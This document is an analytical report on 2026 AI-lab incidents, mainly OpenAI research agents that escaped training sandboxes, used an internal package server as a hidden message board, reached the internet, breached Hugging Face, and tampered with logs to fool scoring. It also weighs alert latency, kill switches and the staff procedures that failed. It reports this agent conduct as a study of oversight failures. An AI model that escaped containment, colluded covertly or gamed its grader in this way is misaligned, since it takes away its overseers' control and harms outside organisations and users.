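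OpenAI limits when alerts reach its staff because of false alarms. According to Diario TI, only alerts about training the most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Staff receive most other alerts during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off notifications for its employees' everyday use of Codex, its coding agent. The company is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This is a sensible use of an engineering control, because a missed alert would stop the activity instead of letting it continue.

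### Eighteen minutes to a person, hours to a stop

On September 20, 2026, a model got around its network restrictions during training, reached the live internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they leave out the slowest step, which was stopping the run. The model first got an answer from outside at 09:50, the alert came at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, according to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*. But the run continued until 12:34, as Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı* also reports. An automatic mechanism should have stopped the run but failed, so an employee stopped it by hand, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*.

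The breach therefore lasted up to 164 minutes, 149 of them after a person had started looking. Halving the time to detection would have saved six minutes. OpenAI's later Control Room system is supposed to cut off a job within 35 seconds of a stop order. That addresses a much larger part of the delay, but it can't speed up the decision to stop if a person has to make it.

The 12-minute alert time comes from a case that the monitors caught. DonanımHaber reports that when OpenAI reviewed its records, it found similar earlier attempts, some of which its systems had failed to detect properly. An average response time that counts only detected breaches would make the system look faster than it is.

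OpenAI also replayed its records of the July incident through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes such an alert would have given its staff time to intervene.

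That is plausible, since 30 hours is a long time, but the result comes from a replay rather than a live test. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the result. Recorded agents also cannot adapt to a new safeguard. Most importantly, the replay tested whether software would raise an alert, not whether a person would understand it and act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had received an alert from a security tool on June 27, weeks before the breach, and failed to act on several warning signs.

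### When is it too late to intervene?

A person who approves an action beforehand can prevent it, but one who responds to an alert can only limit the harm that follows. The damage depends on how fast the harm grows and on the total time it takes to detect it, decide what to do and stop the agent. An agent that takes 20 consequential actions an hour would take six in the 18 minutes that OpenAI allowed itself to assign a person, and about 55 in the 164 minutes before the September run ended.

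Reviewing alerts after an AI has acted can be good enough when harm builds up slowly. An intruder may need hours to get from one computer to its target data, and stopping it halfway can protect the rest. Review can also work when people can undo the harm, such as a change to a program that still has its earlier version. It does not work when an agent publishes a password or wipes the only copy of a database, because the harm is complete before anyone has read the alert.

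Monitoring has one advantage over approval for long-running agents. A reviewer who sees one request at a time may find each of them harmless and miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of the whole course of the agent's work, and concluded that it needs to be able to pause or roll back when necessary. Rollback is especially useful when review comes late, because the reviewer can still reverse some harms that would otherwise be permanent.

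Companies can require human approval only for irreversible actions and monitor the rest. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, an agent might delete files freely but need a person's permission to erase them permanently. Reviewers would have fewer decisions to make and more reason to take each one seriously. However, the company must know in advance which actions are irreversible, and an agent may take one that the company didn't list.

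Later audits deal with what the other arrangements missed. *What Also Happened*, thezvi's commentary on the OpenAI incidents, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents between them. OpenAI said its review covered petabytes of data and could take months, according to Yeniçağ. One finding was that agents had uploaded 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. OpenAI had most of them removed, but this could not undo any viewing or copying that had already happened.

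## Do developers' staff follow their own safety procedures?

Alerts, audits and approval requests usually require an employee to act on them. Developers have disclosed several cases in which that step went wrong, but few clearly involve someone knowingly breaking a rule. In the best-documented case, staff saw the danger but misjudged it, and some of what they knew never reached the people in charge.

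### What the procedures should catch

Most of the internal procedures that matter for safety are of six kinds:

- Code review should catch mistakes and unauthorised changes, whether to a program or to a model's standing instructions.
- Two-person authorisation should stop a single careless or malicious employee. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* mentions approval by several people for sensitive actions among the measures for protecting unreleased models.
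- Checks on a test's set-up should find an internet connection that ought to be closed, a real company where there ought to be a dummy target, or a task that no model can complete.
- Monitoring duties require somebody to switch a monitor on and somebody to respond to it. They should catch dangerous behaviour while a model is still running.
- Incident notification should get a warning from the people who saw a problem to the people who can deal with it, who may work in another team or another company.
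- Sign-off should catch a model whose safeguards are not ready. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers.

### Missed steps and broken rules

The mildest case is Anthropic's. In October 2024, after about a year under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company published a short list of ways it had failed to meet the policy's requirements. Staff had completed one set of tests three days late, and the policy had not made clear how and where to record changes to the tests. In some tests, staff may also have left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic found these lapses by reviewing its own compliance and judged that they posed minimal risk.

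The three-day delay probably did no harm. The weak testing is more worrying because it can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, and the people who approve its release would have no reason to doubt the result. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing both problems, since outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering either.

In February 2025, users noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

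Three months later, Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects, and the public again noticed before the company did. xAI said that someone had changed the account's instructions on May 14 without authorisation, violating company policy and circumventing the required review.

If xAI's account is right, the second incident is the clearest example of an employee breaking a safety rule. The company did not name the person or explain how one employee could get around the review. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review. If software enforces those checks, they are the strongest of the three remedies, because the other two only help people notice a bad change after it has taken effect.

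### Tests with the wrong set-up

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

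A set-up check is meant to prevent this. In a hacking test, the developer asks the model to attack something, so a configuration error can turn an exercise into a crime. The check is also one of the easier procedures to automate. Before a test begins, a program could try to reach an outside address and block the test if it succeeded. This would not catch every route out, but it would catch a connection that someone forgot to close.

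A test can also include the wrong tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI unintentionally gave an impossible task in May 2026. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried and failed to break through the barrier between it and the internet.

ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, had the same problem on a larger scale. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. During the July attack on Hugging Face, agents discussed their tasks on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

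Removing the unsolved tasks would have taken away much of the agents' apparent reason to cheat. But a test of the limits of a model's ability needs some tasks that no earlier model could do, and staff cannot always tell a very hard task from an impossible one. OpenAI's remedy is to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

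OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, 2026. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. The technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), describe what staff did at each stage.

The agents worked in sandboxes. Many had no internet access and were not supposed to communicate with each other, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. During May, agents in training runs found ways to use the server to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

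The leaders responsible for responding to incidents in early July still did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be communicating. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which suggests that the team in May had to rely largely on its own judgement.

On June 27, a security tool detected an unusual scan of the research network. Responders investigated it, although Axios wrote that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

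They drew the wrong conclusion from the right facts. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice. They may have taken signs of an attack as evidence that the test was working, since ExploitGym is supposed to make agents attack software. Somebody had correctly described the core of the problem two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The third warning came late on July 4, when heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' login details, blocked the known routes and told the software's maker about the flaw on July 6. The response to the compromised server was quick and competent, but it did not address the agents' tendency to work together and look for another way out, because the people in charge did not know about that tendency.

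Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents had reached the internet again. Staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, but the agents found others.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in later runs. It would have helped only if OpenAI had also paused similar tests until it understood the message board. Still, the June responders had 14 days before the breach, much longer than the roughly 30 hours between the new monitors' alert and the breach in OpenAI's replay of the incident.

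### What OpenAI was monitoring

Before the attack, OpenAI ran monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Part of the reason is probably that the company had underestimated the model, as Pachocki said. The technical report adds that the monitoring programme had concentrated on internal coding rather than research.

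This left a gap in monitoring the model that most needed it, an internal research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Because OpenAI did not intend to release the model, safeguards designed for customers did not cover it, and a review held only before release would not have covered it either.

OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards on purpose. A filter that blocks hacking requests would make a test of hacking ability useless. Other safeguards would not have spoiled the test. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Some of those instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, but it can follow them and still attack the intended target.

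The security tools that were running detected the scan in June and unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts on July 19. Other evidence was in records that nobody had examined in a way that would reveal it. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had both increased as training went on.

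Those records survived partly because the agents did not manage to alter the important copies. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in an independent investigation of the attack, reports that agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours and then spent days trying to fool the scoring system, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Changes to those logs could have misled even a diligent reviewer.

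### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. On July 19, an alert from OpenAI's own security tool led to the agents responsible, which were still extending their access nearly five hours later. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

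OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it began to suspect its own agents, and told the public a day later. Notification worked reasonably well between the companies, though it had failed inside OpenAI for weeks.

By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving this family of research models had stopped, but on July 29 they found another version still in use and shut that down too. A company cannot reliably get its staff to stop using a model without a complete list of where the model is running.

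OpenAI has also had to answer to a government, after unauthorised model activity affected Australian government websites. Its *Safety Systems* page lists a post with findings and commitments, "How we will do better for Australia".

### Human failure or technical failure?

The attack on Hugging Face was several failures in succession, so the table breaks it into stages.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
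|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing, disclosed in 2024 | Staff completed tests late and may have tested some models too weakly | Human procedure |
| Grok's instructions, February and May 2025 | Somebody changed them without approval | Human procedure |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Tests had the wrong configuration, and models could reach real organisations | Both |
| OpenAI, late May 2026 | Agents got past the internet restrictions, and a team's sighting did not reach the incident leaders | Both |
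| OpenAI, June 26 | Agents used an unknown flaw to take control of Artifactory | Technical barrier |
| OpenAI, June 27 | Staff understood what the agents were doing and let the run continue | Human procedure |
| OpenAI, July 7–13 | Staff restarted tests without the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and agents escaped through new flaws | Both |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A network error let a model reach the internet, and the automatic stop failed | Technical barrier, after a set-up error |

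xAI's account of the Grok cases describes a review that somebody avoided. The cases could also count as both if one argues that xAI should have had software to block an unapproved change, but a missing barrier is different from one that breaks.

OpenAI concluded from the July attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The events of June 27 suggest that it should not rely on its staff alone either. In September, by contrast, the technical barriers failed and an employee stopped the run manually.

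### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies cover every tier of the hierarchy except protective equipment, which would be up to the potential victims.

| Remedy | Tier | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Artifactory from the research environment | Elimination | Not adding another service with the same weakness |
| Training on a stored copy of the web | Substitution | Deciding when to restore live access |
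| Stronger sandboxes and separate network barriers | Engineering | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Control Room's stop within 35 seconds | Engineering | Some decisions to stop a job |
| Mandatory monitoring | Mixed | Responding to alerts |
| Safety reviews between stages | Administrative | The judgement itself |
| Rules on escalation and on who may stop a run | Administrative | Recognising a serious case and acting on it |

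The biggest change is that OpenAI no longer lets its frontier models use the live internet during training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company built an "offline world" of stored web pages for agents to browse instead, and restarted training on October 1 after the September pause. An agent that misbehaves on a stored copy of a government website doesn't harm the government. This protection is better than a faster alert because it doesn't require anyone to spot the misbehaviour in time.

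The isolation is incomplete because OpenAI kept some connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company set its own agents to attack the new environment, they found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that some agents escaped their sandboxes and others communicated between machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and contributed repairs to several open-source projects.

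These tests are partly reassuring because OpenAI looked for the flaws before an uncontrolled agent could use them, but they also show how many it had missed. OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around security, though this claim can cover only the attempts it knows about. It accepts that future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

Anthropic has made a similar change by disabling live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. If staff apply the restriction to every test, it should prevent a forgotten connection from turning another hacking exercise into a real attack.

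Control Room addresses a different weakness, the difficulty of stopping a job once somebody wants to. It cuts the job off from the model, so the job's other software may keep running but gets no further output from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Control Room would have made no difference on June 27, because the staff on call did not want to stop the run.

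### Better barriers and more procedures

The action plan in OpenAI's technical report includes both technical barriers and procedural changes. Most of its 34 changes concern isolation, monitoring and how OpenAI trains and tests its models. Only four concern incident response, the area in which staff missed their chances in May and June. Those four cover what should trigger an escalation, how to escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop or restart an activity.

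Four good rules might be enough, and one of the new ones could have changed the outcome in June, when staff advised that stopping was unnecessary. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have had to show that the June alert was false, and it was not. This is still an administrative control, but a stronger one, because the activity stops when staff are in doubt.

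It applies only if the alert counts as severe, and grading severity is another judgement. When OpenAI tested new safeguards on an earlier model built for long tasks, it reported that the safeguards missed only low-severity misaligned actions. In one example from OpenAI's account, a model logged in to other machines in its user's area without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach other employees' machines. The low rating may be right, but the behaviour looks like the early signs that staff underestimated in June.

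The monitoring requirement had a similar weakness. In August, it covered only models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it depended on staff judging a new model's level correctly, and they had already underestimated one. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex, according to Business Today. This broader coverage leaves staff less to estimate, though they still have to decide which models count as frontier models.

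OpenAI also became more careful about restarting work. In early July, it resumed tests about two days after discovering the compromised server. After the attack, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then considered each kind of work separately before allowing it again. This takes up a good deal of research time. Like the July 7 restart, it relies on reviewers who know what to look for, but they now have better information and no longer need to treat a quick restart as the default.

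Some of the technical changes will need procedures to keep them in place. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. Such permissions tend to build up again as employees ask for access to finish urgent work. According to the technical report, human error and a series of apparently unrelated changes can also open new gaps. OpenAI plans to have its own models test the barriers continuously.

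OpenAI can also reverse its ban on live internet access. The company intends to keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it has not said what those safeguards would be. The protection will therefore depend on the judgement of whoever decides that the models no longer need the ban.

### Who checks the companies' accounts?

Almost everything known about these failures comes from the companies responsible. The main exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

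The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, so they offer little independent evidence about the staff. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI also defined the incident as the period from July 7 to July 13. The investigators' own dates begin on June 26, which still leaves out the sighting in May. The Decoder reports that METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to interview employees. Interviews might explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, which can't be learned from logs of the agents' actions.

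OpenAI accepts slightly less blame in its technical report than in the companion post published the same day. In the report, it writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post it writes that they "should have". The report's table of key technical events omits both the sighting in May and the advice on June 27, although both appear in the main text. The table's title may explain the omission, but anyone who relied on the table would conclude that the agents had simply got past the technical controls.

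Nobody has published how many times these procedures worked. If xAI's reviewers had checked 5,000 changes to Grok's instructions before someone bypassed them, the review process would seem much more reliable than if they had checked only 20. Successful reviews and timely warnings rarely become news, so the disclosed cases can show how procedures fail but not how often.

These examples also come mainly from failures that outsiders could see. Users noticed Grok's behaviour, and Hugging Face noticed the intruder. When an employee skips a check and nothing visibly goes wrong, the public learns of it only if the company looks for the lapse and publishes it, as Anthropic did in 2024. OpenAI has now published a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six initial reports. Similar reports on steps that staff missed, including minor ones, would show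 much more clearly how reliable these procedures are, although the first company to publish them would probably look worse than its competitors.
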